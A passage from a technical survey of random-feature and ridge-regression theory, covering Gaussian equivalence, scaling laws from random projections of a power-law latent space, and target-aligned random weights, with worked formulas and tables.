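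Training also reduced the number of directions in which the features vary at all, from the full 2,352 to 380 after 200 epochs. The equation for κ implies that the peak at tiny λ should occur where n equals this number, because with more samples κ goes to zero along with λ. Feature learning can therefore move the interpolation threshold to a much smaller sample size without changing the number of features. Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, saw a similar shift on MNIST.

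Schröder and colleagues used the odd-even task and a ReLU network with layers of the same width, and divided the images into four parts. They used one part to train the network, one to train the readout, one to compute the covariances and one to measure the test error. The theory remained accurate throughout training for every ridge strength they tried.

With the ridge penalty optimized at each stage of training, the test error first rose above its value for the untrained network and then fell far below it. Loureiro and colleagues saw the same pattern in a different experiment, where random features outperformed those from early in training. Feature learning can therefore make the features temporarily worse. The theory allows two explanations, a higher error floor or poorer alignment, and the error curves alone don't distinguish between them.

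That experiment used artificial images so that samples were unlimited. Loureiro and colleagues used a generator network to turn sets of 100 random numbers into images resembling those in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They labelled the images with a second network, trained on the real photographs, and trained a third network on 30,000 of the labelled images. They then used fresh images to fit a readout on the third network's features by logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a label. With covariances estimated from a million further images, the theory matched the classification errors well at every stage of the third network's training.

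### Why a Gaussian model works for images, and where it fails

Although images and ReLU features are not Gaussian, squared error depends only on variances and covariances, as already explained. Loureiro and colleagues add that sample covariances behave similarly for a wide range of distributions, a known result of random matrix theory.

Schröder and colleagues proved part of this explanation. If the inputs are Gaussian and the feature maps stretch distances by at most a bounded factor, the test error for fixed λ > 0 differs from the formula by order 1/√n. Fixed deep networks whose weight matrices have bounded norm satisfy the condition on the maps, whether or not their weights are random. The features themselves don't have to be Gaussian.

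Changing the measure of error can break the agreement between theory and experiment here too. On the odd-even task, Loureiro and colleagues kept the same ridge readout but counted wrong signs instead of squared errors, and the theory no longer matched the results. The theory also did not match the error of logistic regression on real grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs labelled as animal or not, although it was accurate for generated photographs. The regression's predictions on the real photographs had visibly non-Gaussian tails.

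Clusters are one source of such failures. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) studied mixtures of Gaussian clusters and found that replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian gives the right errors if all clusters have the same covariance, the target weights are uncorrelated with the cluster means, and the loss and labels are symmetric under a change of sign. Even a small correlation between the target weights and the cluster means can make the errors wrong. A target in a random direction satisfies the condition on the means, since in high dimension it is nearly perpendicular to all of them.

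Real labels usually don't satisfy it. MNIST images cluster by digit, and the digit determines whether the label is odd or even. The ridge predictions probably worked anyway because Ω and b came from the whole dataset, so they already included the spread between clusters and its correlation with the labels. For other losses, a mixture may be the better model. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) argues that Gaussian mixtures describe the errors in a wide range of tasks, including some with random features or generated images.

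Another limitation is that the covariances are estimated from a finite dataset of N samples. The estimated floor is then the training error of a least-squares fit to all N samples, which is too low because the fit also matches some of the noise. For Gaussian data with p < N, the estimate is too low by a fraction p/N of the true value, counting label noise as part of the floor. In the MNIST experiment of Schröder and colleagues, p was 2,352 and N was 27,805, so the expected shortfall is about 8%.

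If p is at least N, the least-squares fit is generally perfect and the estimated floor is zero. Loureiro and colleagues saw this when using kernel regression to separate the digits 8 and 9, with only 7,000 images in total. The theory predicted that the test error would fall to zero as n approached 7,000, but the actual error levelled off above zero. They recommend the method only when n is much smaller than the full dataset. Generalised cross-validation avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate the population covariances. Wei and colleagues show that such estimates converge slowly when the features far outnumber the samples.

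### The features are an input

The Gaussian covariate model gives the test error for a set of learned features, but it does not determine how training produces them. To predict the effect of 50 epochs of training, one has to train the network for 50 epochs and measure Ω and b. A theory of feature learning would have to derive Ω and b from the data, the initial weights and the training procedure.

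For random weights, Gaussian equivalence gives the covariances, and Schröder and colleagues extended the formulas to deep networks, including ones with structured random weights. They then applied the formulas to trained networks. In one experiment with 1,400 training samples, the formulas still predicted the test error after 3,000 epochs, and the trained features outperformed ridge regression on the raw inputs at every sample size tested. The formulas treat the features as a linear map of the input plus noise, but training can still help because it changes how strongly the ridge penalty shrinks each input direction.

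In another experiment, on Gaussian inputs with the same variance as MNIST images, the formulas were accurate before training but became less accurate as training went on. Schröder and colleagues suspect that a few eigenvalues of the weight matrices had grown much larger than the rest. This agrees with *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), which found that a single large gradient step removes a property of the weights that existing proofs of Gaussian equivalence rely on.

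### Fitting features and readout on the same samples

The theory also assumes that the features were chosen without using the readout's training samples. Otherwise the features have different covariances on those samples than on new data. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the input consists of n/2 independent Gaussian variables, the target is linear with variance 1, and the label noise has variance 1. We fit the labels by ordinary least squares on n samples, treat the prediction as a single learned feature x, and then fit one readout weight a on top of it.

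| | Variance of x | Covariance of x with the label | Fitted a | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout fitted on the same samples | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Readout fitted on fresh samples | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the old samples, x contains some of the same noise as the labels, which inflates its covariance with them. The readout therefore trusts the feature fully and does no better on new data than predicting zero. On fresh samples the feature has no such advantage, so the readout halves it, which also halves the test error. (A single weight needs few fresh samples. A wide readout would need many, which would leave fewer for learning the features.)

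The Gaussian covariate model, given the true covariances of x, predicts a test error of 0.5 in both cases, which is wrong by a factor of two when the samples are reused. Generalised cross-validation also fails on the reused samples, giving an estimate of about 0.5 when the true error on fresh noisy labels is 2. This is because the training error is 0.5 and, with only one feature, the correction factor is close to 1.

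The experiments differ in whether they used separate data to learn the features and to fit the readout. Schröder and colleagues kept the samples separate, Loureiro and colleagues used fresh images for the readout in their generator experiment, and Wei and colleagues used networks that had learned their features from ImageNet. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the network had already trained on every image later used to fit or test the readout.

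Theory and simulation agree there because both treat the dataset as the whole population and fit the readout to a random sample of it. The agreement is good evidence for the ridge formula, but it does not show how the features would perform on clothes outside the dataset. Some of the apparent benefit of training may be memorisation.

Most networks train all their layers on the same samples, so a theory with fixed features can describe only part of what they do. For the 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues measured a classification error of 19.0% with fixed pretrained features and 15.9% after training the whole network further.

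## Random projections of a large latent space

The Gaussian covariate model takes the covariances of the features as an input. If the features are random projections of z, these covariances follow from the covariance of z alone, and a realistic choice for it makes the test error fall as a power of the number of features or samples. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the test loss of large language models falls as a power of model size or dataset size until the other becomes the bottleneck. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) reproduces this behaviour in a regression problem with a frozen feature map, which makes its model a useful baseline for judging what feature learning adds.

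### The model

The latent vector z is Gaussian, and the eigenvalues of its covariance Ψ follow a power law,

ψ_I = ψ₁/I^(1+α), for I = 1, …, M,

with α > 0. The labels are y = θ·z, where the entries of θ are independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/M. Every latent direction therefore affects the target, and on average direction I carries an amount of target variance proportional to ψ_I. The observed features are

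x = Wz/√M,

where W is a p × M matrix of independent standard Gaussian weights, drawn without reference to θ. The learner fits a ridge readout to n samples as before. M is much larger than both p and n, and for now there is no label noise.

In the notation of the Gaussian covariate model, Ω = WΨWᵀ/M and Φ = ΨWᵀ/√M. The features are imperfect only because there are fewer of them than latent directions. They contain no added noise, unlike those in the latent-space model.

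### Why a linear projection can replace a nonlinear map

Maloney and colleagues use the spectra of real data to justify modelling a neural network layer as a linear map. They computed the covariance eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values each, and of Wikipedia text encoded as vectors of 768 numbers. In both cases the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law from about the tenth onwards, with no gap between signal and noise. The power law ends at the number of samples or the number of input dimensions, whichever is smaller.

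They then passed 15,000 photographs through random feature maps. A linear map with more than 3,072 outputs only added zero eigenvalues. A random ReLU layer extended the power law as the number of features grew, up to the limit set by the number of samples. The number of useful features therefore depends on the smaller of p and n and is no longer limited by the number of pixels.

A linear projection from a latent space with M much larger than p and n has the same property and is far easier to analyse. The vector z then represents a long list of nonlinear functions of the image rather than the image itself. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, suggest that z could contain, for example, all the polynomial or Fourier functions of a much smaller input.

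The replacement is not exact, because the ReLU layer slightly lowered the exponent of the spectrum, whereas a linear projection leaves it unchanged. Approximating the ReLU layer by a linear function of the pixels plus noise would not have worked. Maloney and colleagues note that such approximations are accurate for the largest eigenvalues but not for the small ones, where the extension happens.

A latent space larger than the dataset need not contradict the hidden manifold model, in which a few latent variables generate many pixels, because the two models use different notions of dimension. One common measure of dimension is how fast the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the number of samples n grows. On a d-dimensional surface, this distance falls as n^(−1/d). In simulations of the power-law model, it fell roughly as n^(−α/12), regardless of M. By this measure, data with α =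 1 have about 12 dimensions, even if M is in the thousands.

### The solution without a ridge

The first step is to average over the labels. For a given projection and training set, the prediction is linear in θ, so the test error is quadratic in θ. Replacing each product θ_Iθ_J by its average, which is 1/M if I = J and zero otherwise, leaves an expression in W and the latent training vectors.

The difficult part of this expression is the inverse matrix (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹. One can expand it in powers of XᵀX/(nλ) and average each term over the samples. The average of a product of Gaussian variables is a sum over all the ways of pairing them, with one covariance for each pair. For the second-order term this gives

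E(XᵀX)² = n²Ω² + nΩ² + nΩ·tr(Ω),

where tr(Ω) is the summed variance of the features. Because tr(Ω) grows with p, the first and last terms are of order n² when p and n grow together, while the middle term is only of order n.

Feynman diagrams, a tool from particle physics, keep track of the pairings. One draws the factors in a row and connects each pair with an arc. The middle term above is the one whose arcs cross. At every order, diagrams with crossings become negligible in the limit, so only the planar ones count. There are still infinitely many of these, but they nest inside one another in a way that turns their sum into a geometric series. The result is

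E(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ = (κ/(nλ))·(Ω + κI)⁻¹,

where κ is the renormalised ridge and satisfies the same equation as in the Gaussian covariate model.

Since Ω depends on the random weights W, a second average remains. It uses the same sums, with the p features in the role of the n samples, and replaces κ by another renormalised ridge ν that acts on the latent covariance Ψ. Let m be the smaller of p and n, and m′ the larger. As λ → 0, the solution is

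test error = (mν/M)/(1 − m/m′), where ν solves Σ_I ψ_I/(ψ_I + ν) = m.

The second equation is the counting rule from the latent-space model, with m in place of n. The quantity mν/M equals (1/M)Σ_I ψ_I·ν/(ψ_I + ν), so direction I loses a fraction ν/(ψ_I + ν) of its variance.

For p < n, mν/M is the average error floor, and the factor 1/(1 − p/n) is the usual increase in error from fitting a readout to a finite sample. For n < p, mν/M is the target variance that n samples leave undetermined even with unlimited features.

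For a power-law spectrum and m far below M,

mν = kψ₁/m^α, with k = [(π/(1+α))/sin(π/(1+α))]^(1+α).

The test error therefore falls as m^(−α), where α comes directly from the latent spectrum. Once p or n far exceeds the other, increasing it further has almost no effect on the error, which plateaus at a level set by the smaller one. Simulations by Maloney and colleagues with M = 6,000 match the formula closely, except for large fluctuations when there are fewer than about ten samples or features.

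When α = 1, k = π²/4 and the total variance of the target is π²ψ₁/(6M), so the error floor is 1.5/p as a fraction of the target variance. A hundred random features leave 1.5% of the variance unexplained, and a thousand leave 0.15%.

### Zhang's solution for any ridge

Without a ridge, the test error diverges at p = n. Maloney and colleagues could remove the peak in simulations by tuning λ, but had no exact formula for the result. Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, summed the planar diagrams for every ridge strength. To write the solution in the present notation, let

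D₁ = Σ_I ψ_I/(ψ_I + ν) and D₂ = Σ_I (ψ_I/(ψ_I + ν))².

Then ν solves

nλM = ν(p − D₁)(n − D₁),

and the test error is

(ν/M) · np(D₁ − D₂) / [np − D₁² − (n + p − 2D₁)D₂].

The same formulas follow from the Gaussian covariate model if one averages its test error over W and θ.

D₁ is the number of latent directions that the fit effectively uses. As λ → 0 it rises to m, and a stronger ridge lowers it. For the power-law spectrum with M very large, the test error is lowest when

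(p − D₁)(n − D₁) = 2D₁²/(α(1 + α)).

For α = 1 the solution is D₁ = np/(n + p), and the lowest test error, as a fraction of the target variance, is

1.5·(1/n + 1/p).

The table applies these results to n = 1,000 samples with α = 1 and M much larger than p. Test errors are percentages of the target variance.

| p | Test error, λ → 0 | Test error, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
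| 1,000 | diverges | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| 10,000 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

Tuning the ridge makes a large difference near p = n and almost none when one number is ten times the other.

Maloney and colleagues had fitted the error in their tuned simulations with a formula proportional to (1/n + 1/p)^α. According to the exact solution, this formula is correct for α = 1 when M is very large. For other exponents it is correct only when p and n are far apart. At p = n, with the constant they derived from the solution without a ridge, it is about 9% too low for α = 0.5 and 39% too high for α = 2.

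The best ridge also follows a power law. Combining the condition for the minimum with the equation for ν gives

nλ = (2k/(α(1 + α))) · (ψ₁/M) · D₁^(1−α).

If p and n grow in proportion, the best total penalty nλ grows for α < 1 and shrinks for α > 1. For α = 1 it stays at 1.5 times the average variance of an observed feature. Zhang suggests that scaling laws for the ridge could help tune models in practice.

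### The symmetry between features and samples

Exchanging p and n leaves both formulas unchanged if nλ stays the same. So at the same nλ, a model with a thousand features trained on ten thousand samples has the same expected test error as one with ten thousand features trained on a thousand samples. Maloney and colleagues used this duality to obtain the solution for n < p from the one for p < n, and Zhang showed that the duality matches whole sets of diagrams with one another.

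A short argument shows where the symmetry comes from. Write the latent training vectors as the rows of GΨ^(1/2), where G is an n × M matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The matrix of observed features is then

X = GΨ^(1/2)Wᵀ/√M.

G and W are the same kind of random matrix and differ only in their number of rows. After averaging over θ, the test error is 1/M times the sum of the squared entries of Ψ^(1/2) − T, with

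T = Ψ^(1/2)Wᵀ(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹XᵀGΨ^(1/2)/√M.

Exchanging G and W turns T into its transpose, which has the same squared entries in a different order. The expected test error is therefore exactly symmetric, even for small p and n.

The symmetry depends on several assumptions. The target must have no preferred direction, W must be random and independent of the data, and the labels must be free of noise. With label noise of variance σ² and no ridge, Maloney and colleagues find an additional error of

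σ²p/(n − p) for p < n, and σ²(α + n/(p − n)) for n < p.

The noise enters once per sample, so it averages out with unlimited samples. Even with unlimited features, it still adds ασ² to the error for any number of samples n far below M.

The symmetry also implies that features and samples are equally valuable. For a fixed product np, the sum 1/n + 1/p is smallest when n = p. Maloney and colleagues explain this by saying that each new sample reveals roughly one more latent direction, and the model needs one more feature to represent it.

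### What happens beyond the latent dimension

The plateau begins when one of p and n outgrows the other, well before either reaches M, the number of latent directions. If p exceeds M, the observed features contain all of z and the error floor is zero. As n then approaches M from below, the error falls to zero in proportion to 1 − n/M, much faster than the power law. By symmetry, the same happens if n exceeds M and p approaches it. Once both exceed M, the readout recovers the target exactly in the absence of noise.

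With label noise, once n exceeds M, the error is σ²M/(n − M), the ordinary least-squares result for M parameters. It falls roughly as 1/n, which is slower than the earlier power law when α > 1 and faster when α < 1. Maloney and colleagues suggest looking for such a change of slope in language models, since it could reveal the size of their latent space. The experiments available in 2022 had shown no sign of one.

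### What a random projection leaves out

The projection does not use the labels. The cross-covariance Φ averages to zero over W, so any correlation between an individual feature and the target is due to chance and is as likely to be negative as positive.

These chance correlations can still be large because of the spectrum. The average squared covariance between a feature and the target, divided by the product of their average variances, is

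Σψ_I²/(Σψ_I)².

If all latent variances were equal, this would be 1/M. For α = 1 and large M it is 0.4, because the feature and the target both depend heavily on the same few top directions.

Together, p random features capture the top latent directions well and the rest poorly. For α = 1, they miss 2.4% of the variance in latent direction number p/10 and 71% in number p. The features work for the target because its variance is also concentrated in the top directions, and they would work equally well on average for any other target drawn in the same way.

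Comparing random projection with two better choices of features shows how much error it adds. If we knew Ψ but not θ, the best features would be the top p latent directions. In this model, using them lowers the error floor only by a constant factor. For α = 1 that factor is π²/4, or about 2.5, and the floor still falls as 1/p. If we knew θ, the single feature θ·z would remove the floor entirely. The next step up from random projection is a projection that depends on the target, and its error floor can lie anywhere between these two cases.

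Maloney and colleagues conclude that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, since their model has both the power law and the plateau without it. Zhang agrees. The model shows that power laws can arise from the data alone, but in trained networks, feature learning could still change the exponent of a power law that would have existed without it.

### Unequal exponents without feature learning

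The argument for the symmetry requires W and G to be the same kind of random matrix. They no longer are if training changes W in response to the labels, so different exponents for model size and dataset size might be a sign that a network has learned features.

The exponents for model size and dataset size may well differ in language models, and Kaplan and colleagues measured unequal ones. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model and dataset should grow in proportion as computing budgets increase, which Maloney and colleagues take as evidence that the exponents are equal. Sous and Winer object that slightly unequal exponents would lead to nearly the same allocation of compute.

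Sous and Winer also show that unequal exponents can arise with a frozen map. They keep the random linear projection and the random target weights but make the latent variables sparse. Latent variable j is usually zero. With probability 1/j^(1+α₁) it takes one of the values ±1/j^((1+α₂)/2), with a random sign. Its variance is 1/j^(2+α₁+α₂), so the spectrum is a power law with

α = 1 + α₁ + α₂.

One of their examples of such a variable is a rare medical term, which appears in few documents but is very informative when it does.

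For α₁ > 0, the test error without a ridge scales as

p^(−α) + n^(−α/(1+α₁)).

The first term is the same as for Gaussian latent variables. The second falls more slowly because many variables are never active in the training set. Variable j is active in about n/j^(1+α₁) of the n samples, which is less than one when j exceeds n^(1/(1+α₁)). The data contain no information about the target weights of variables that were never active, so the readout can't learn them, however many features it has.

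In the experiments of Sous and Winer, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.3, so the error falls as p^(−2.3) but only as n^(−1.15). Only about 177 latent variables are active in at least one of 10,000 samples, so the double descent peak moves from p = n to p equal to the number of these variables. Their simulations agreed with both exponents, and curves for many combinations of p and n fell onto a single curve after rescaling. For α₁ between −1 and 0, variables are active often enough that the two exponents are equal again.

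Gaussian formulas for squared error fail in the sparse model. Gaussian latent variables with the same covariances would give an exponent of 2.3 for both p and n. The formulas assume that sample covariances behave like those of Gaussian data, but here the sample variance of a rare variable is usually zero. The symmetry argument no longer applies because G is now mostly zeros while W is still dense, so exchanging them changes the problem.

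The asymmetry was weaker but still present when Sous and Winer replaced the linear map with a frozen random ReLU layer. On dense data, the error fell with an exponent of about 1.5 in both p and n. On sparse data, the exponent was also about 1.5 in p, but about 1.2 in n. The theory covers neither label noise nor a positive ridge, but it is enough to rule out the proposed test, because unequal exponents may come from learned features or from rare latent variables. Comparing with a frozen map on the same data is a better way to tell which.

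### Exponents that depend on the optimiser

Exponents can also depend on the optimiser used to train the readout. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) used up to 5,000 frozen random ReLU features of 1,000 Gaussian inputs with a power-law spectrum. They compared plain gradient descent, which learns high-variance directions first, with several optimisers that rescale the updates, including the natural gradient, which learns all directions at the same rate. For inputs whose variances fall as 1/i², they fitted an exponent in p of 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient.

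This difference results from limited training time. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps, and at 5,000 features its loss was still 86% above the best achievable. The natural gradient in this experiment amounts to solving the least-squares problem directly, so it had no such shortfall. Ramani and Jain attribute part of the gap to the limited number of steps, but with more samples than features the training loss has a single minimum, so gradient descent would eventually reach practically the same readout and exponent. The exponents of large networks, which also train for a limited time, may therefore partly reflect the choice of optimiser.

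## Random projections aligned with the target

A random projection that ignores the target leaves an error floor, while the single feature θ·z leaves none. Trained first layers presumably fall somewhere in between. To study these intermediate cases without modelling training, theorists draw random weights from a distribution that favours some latent directions. The resulting features resemble those of a network that has partly learned the target, and the test error still has an exact formula.

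### One favoured direction

Suppose z consists of M uncorrelated latent features of variance 1, and the target is e·z for some unit vector e, without label noise. The observed features are x_j = w_j·z for j = 1, …, p, with p < M. The Gaussian weight vectors w_j have variance 1 + s² along e and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to e. A direction whose variance differs from the rest in this way is called a spike. The model is an ordinary random projection when s² = 0.

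To find how much of the target variance a readout can capture with unlimited data, split each w_j into its component u_j along e and a remainder v_j perpendicular to e. Then

x = u(e·z) + noise,

where u is the vector of the u_j. The noise comes from the other M − 1 latent directions and has covariance N = VVᵀ, where the rows of V are the v_j. The covariance between x and the target is u, and Ω = uuᵀ + N, so the captured share is uᵀ(uuᵀ + N)⁻¹u. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting such a sum, turns this into

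uᵀN⁻¹u / (1 + uᵀN⁻¹u).

Here uᵀN⁻¹u is the signal-to-noise ratio of the best linear combination of the features. The entries of u have variance 1 + s² and are independent of N, so the average ratio is 1 + s² times the trace of N⁻¹. For a Gaussian V, the average of N⁻¹ is I/(M − p − 2). When M and p are large, the captured share is therefore close to

q/(1 + q), with q = (1 + s²)p/(M − p).

In this section, q is this ratio, not the variance of the prediction. The table gives the results for M = 1,000 and p = 100. The last column is the least-squares test error with n = 200 samples, which is the floor divided by 1 − p/n.

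| s² | Share of target variance captured | Unaligned features needed for the same share | Test error, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 100 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 526 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.92 | 917 | 0.17 |

A weak bias in the weights can have a large effect. At s² = 9, the direction e accounts for about 1% of the squared length of a typical weight vector, and a single feature shares about 1% of its variance with the target. A hundred such features together explain 53% of the target's variance, because a readout can average away much of their noise. The features explain half of it when s² = M/p − 2, so a wider layer needs less alignment to reach that level.

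The spike may also point in a slightly wrong direction. If η is the cosine of the angle between the spike and e, the captured share becomes

η²·q/(1 + q) + (1 − η²)·p/M.

A spike perpendicular to the target uses up at most one of the p dimensions that the features span, so the features still capture about p/M of the target, as they would without a spike.

### Aligned weights are equivalent to aligned data

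Giving the first-layer weights a covariance has the same effect as changing the data, according to Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2023), in *Learning Curves for Deep Structured Gaussian Feature Models*. If the weights have covariance Γ, one can write w_j = Γ^(1/2)g_j, where g_j has variance 1 in every direction. Then

w_j·z = g_j·(Γ^(1/2)z) and θ·z = (Γ^(−1/2)θ)·(Γ^(1/2)z).

Replacing z by Γ^(1/2)z and θ by Γ^(−1/2)θ therefore leaves every feature and label unchanged. The example above is an ordinary random projection of data with variance 1 + s² along e. The same substitution works for nonlinear features φ(w_j·z) because they also depend on z only through w_j·z.

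Results about unaligned weights and structured data thus carry over to aligned weights. Mel and Pennington (2022) give the most general one for nonlinear features in *Anisotropic Random Feature Regression in High Dimensions*, allowing any input covariance and any linear target. They compare targets with the same total variance on the same inputs. One target is more strongly aligned than another if the ratio of its squared weights to the other's never falls as the variance of the input direction increases. Some pairs of targets can't be ranked this way, for example if one has more weight at both ends of the spectrum and less in the middle.

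Mel and Pennington prove that, for comparable pairs, the more strongly aligned target never has higher test error. They also split the error into bias, the error of the average prediction over all random draws, and variance, the scatter of predictions around that average. Stronger alignment never raises the bias, but it can raise the variance. In the one-spike example, their theorem corresponds to turning the spike towards e while keeping s² fixed.

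### Cliffs in the learning curves

A strongly uneven input covariance also changes how the error depends on the number of features, p. Mel and Pennington divided the M input directions into two or three equal groups, each with a variance at least 100,000 times smaller than that of the group before. With nearly linear features and n = 1.2M samples, the test error dropped sharply whenever p passed a multiple of M/2 (for two groups) or M/3 (for three). The double descent peak also appeared at p = n. Tuning the ridge penalty removed the peak but not the drops.

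The formula for the floor of a random projection explains the cliffs. If two groups of directions have variances 1 and 10⁻⁵, and the target has equal weights in all directions, nearly all of the target's variance lies in the first group. When p is below M/2, the features can't span the first group, and they miss a fraction of about 1 − 2p/M of its variance. Above M/2, they capture the first group almost completely and begin to capture the second. The floor is 10% of the target variance at p = 0.45M and 0.01% at p = 0.55M. A ridge can't remove this drop, because the drop comes from the information in the features, not from overfitting.

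If the target is more strongly aligned with the high-variance directions, the first cliff becomes more pronounced relative to the others. Strongly nonlinear features smooth the cliffs because their nonlinear part acts as noise that hides the low-variance directions. A network with a frozen first layer can therefore improve suddenly as it gets wider, provided the data have a large gap in their spectrum.

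Mel and Pennington found several peaks in the curves as the sample size n increased, each where n became just large enough to fit another group of directions. More nonlinearity removed these peaks, starting with those from the weakest directions. By contrast, they prove that as p increases, an aligned target without a ridge gives at most one peak followed by a second descent, though some strongly misaligned targets gave an extra peak.

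### Structure in later layers

A deep network could in principle favour the target in every layer. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan tested this idea with a chain of random linear layers, each drawn independently with its own weight covariance. They used the replica method to derive the test error of a readout trained on the last layer without a ridge penalty.

If the number of samples and the width of every layer exceed M, fitting the readout amounts to least squares on z, so the structure of the weights doesn't affect the error, even in the first layer. If the narrowest layer has fewer units than both the number of samples and the number of latent variables, the error depends on that layer's width and on the structure of the first layer's input weights. In this second case, their formula for unlimited data gives the same q/(1 + q) as the example, however many layers follow.

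Structure in later layers matters only if samples are scarcer than both latent variables and hidden units. It can then never lower the error, which is smallest when the later layers have no structure at all. For wide layers, the effect is the same as a reduction in width. If the units of a layer have unequal variances ω, a layer of width p acts as if it had only

p·(average of ω)²/(average of ω²)

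units. If half of the units have variance 9 and the other half variance 1, a layer of 1,000 units acts like one of about 610.

The first layer differs from later ones because its weights act directly on z, where the target has a fixed direction. Once the data have passed through random weights, the combination of hidden units that best represents the target is also random. A later layer drawn independently can align with this combination only by chance, so weighting some directions more heavily in that layer just concentrates the signal on fewer units.

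Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan see their result as consistent with the idea that learning features in the first layer suffices for a deep linear model with a single target direction. But the result assumes that the layers are independent of one another, and their formula contains no products of covariances from different layers. Training adjusts each layer in response to the others, so the result does not show that learning in later layers is useless.

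Even within the model, structured weights can lower the error if the estimator draws its readout at random from a Bayesian posterior and the prior variance is large enough. For the usual ridge readout, Atanasov and colleagues later confirmed that structured weights can limit performance, and found that such weights can also change how fast the error approaches its infinite-width value.

### When nonlinear random features beat linear regression

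In the proportional limit, Gaussian equivalence reduces nonlinear random features of unstructured data to linear features plus noise, so they have no advantage over a well-tuned linear regression on the inputs. Yet they often beat linear regression on real data. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features*, attribute the difference to correlation between the labels and the directions in which the inputs vary most.

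Their inputs z have variance 1 + s² along one unit vector and variance 1 in all other directions. The label is a nonlinear function of the input's component along a second unit vector, and η is again the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The features are φ(w_j·z) with unaligned random weights w_j.

Demir and Doğan expand both φ and the label function in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. The covariance between a feature and the label is then a sum of terms

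φ_k f_k r_j^k / k!,

where φ_k and f_k are the k-th coefficients of the two functions and r_j is the correlation between w_j·z and the component of z that determines the label. Without a spike, r_j is of order 1/√M. The linear terms of all the features add up to something useful, but the quadratic terms are of order 1/M each and vanish even when taken together. With a strong spike, r_j is larger by a factor of about

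A = s²η/√(1 + s²η²).

The theorem shows that nonlinear features remain equivalent to noisy linear ones as long as A stays bounded as M grows. For larger A, they are equivalent to a noisy polynomial model whose degree can increase with A. A can grow without bound only if there is both a strong spike and alignment. If the two directions are unrelated, η is of order 1/√M, and A stays bounded for every spike that the theorem covers.

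The bound on A is sufficient for linear behaviour but probably far from necessary. When p is proportional to M, the sum of the squared quadratic terms over all the features is of order A⁴/M. This sum is negligible until A reaches about M^(1/4), which for a well-aligned spike means s² of about √M. The proof covers only spikes that grow more slowly than √M, so the real transition seems to lie at the edge of the proof's range.

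The simulations of Demir and Doğan agree with this estimate. With M = 400 and p = 500, they compared the best linear φ with the best cubic polynomial. At s² = √M = 20, the two errors were nearly equal up to η = 0.3, then diverged gradually, and were clearly different above η = 0.6. With perfect alignment, the errors began to differ once s² exceeded about 11.

A large A is not enough if φ and the label function have no matching terms. When the labels came from a ReLU, ReLU features did better than their noisy linear equivalent but tanh features did not. The result was reversed for tanh labels, because ReLU has a quadratic coefficient but no cubic one, while tanh has a cubic coefficient but no quadratic one. Overfitting can also cancel the gain. At intermediate sample sizes, the double descent peak made ReLU features worse than the best linear ones.

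Demir and Doğan also classified CIFAR-10 photographs as airplanes or cars, using 3,072 random features and 4,000 samples. They controlled the correlation between inputs and labels by blending the true labels with random ones. The random-feature model's advantage over the noisy linear model grew with the correlation, including when they added noise to the images so that the two models matched at weak correlation. This test isolates the effect of correlation less well than the simulations do, because random labels also leave less signal for any model to learn, which would by itself narrow the gap.

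They describe their result as "the baseline that feature-learning methods must improve upon". If a nonlinear network beats linear regression on structured data, part of its advantage may therefore have nothing to do with feature learning. But under Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's substitution, a spike in the weights has the same effect as a spike in the data. A first layer that learns to favour the right direction would therefore capture more of a linear target and also make the features sensitive to curvature along that direction.

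### Do trained weights look like this?

Random weights with a chosen covariance are a useful model of training only if trained weights resemble them. Schröder and colleagues cite experiments by Guth and colleagues, who replaced the weights of trained networks with random draws that had matching statistics. The new networks could perform about as well as the originals, and for some tasks matching the weight covariances was enough. Schröder and colleagues call such networks Gaussian rainbow networks. Each layer's covariance may depend on the weights of earlier layers, which allows coordination between layers that Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's model excludes.

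To calculate the test error, Schröder and colleagues replace each layer by a linear map plus noise. The features of the whole network become

x ≈ W_eff z + noise with covariance C_eff,

where W_eff is proportional to the product of all the weight matrices, and C_eff collects the noise that each layer adds, as transformed by the layers after it. They proved that this gives the right feature covariances for two layers and conjecture it for more. In a simulation with four layers and M = 1,000, the theory agreed with the measured errors even though two layers shared the same weights and the covariance of a third depended on them.

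The same formulas predicted the error of a readout on trained features. Before training, the weights treat all input directions alike, so the noisy features can't do better than a tuned ridge regression on the inputs. The trained features did better, evidently because training had weakened the effective ridge penalty in the useful directions.

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the formulas lost accuracy during one network's training because of a few very large weight eigenvalues. That would fit the results of Demir and Doğan, since a linear equivalent leaves out the curvature that a strong spike makes available.

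More direct evidence about which directions the weights favour comes from Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*. They compare two matrices for each layer. One is WᵀW, which measures how strongly the weights respond to each input direction. The other is

G = average of (gradient)(gradient)ᵀ,

where the gradient is that of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. It measures how much the output depends on each direction. Earlier work had found the two matrices to be highly correlated in trained networks of many kinds, including image classifiers and language models.

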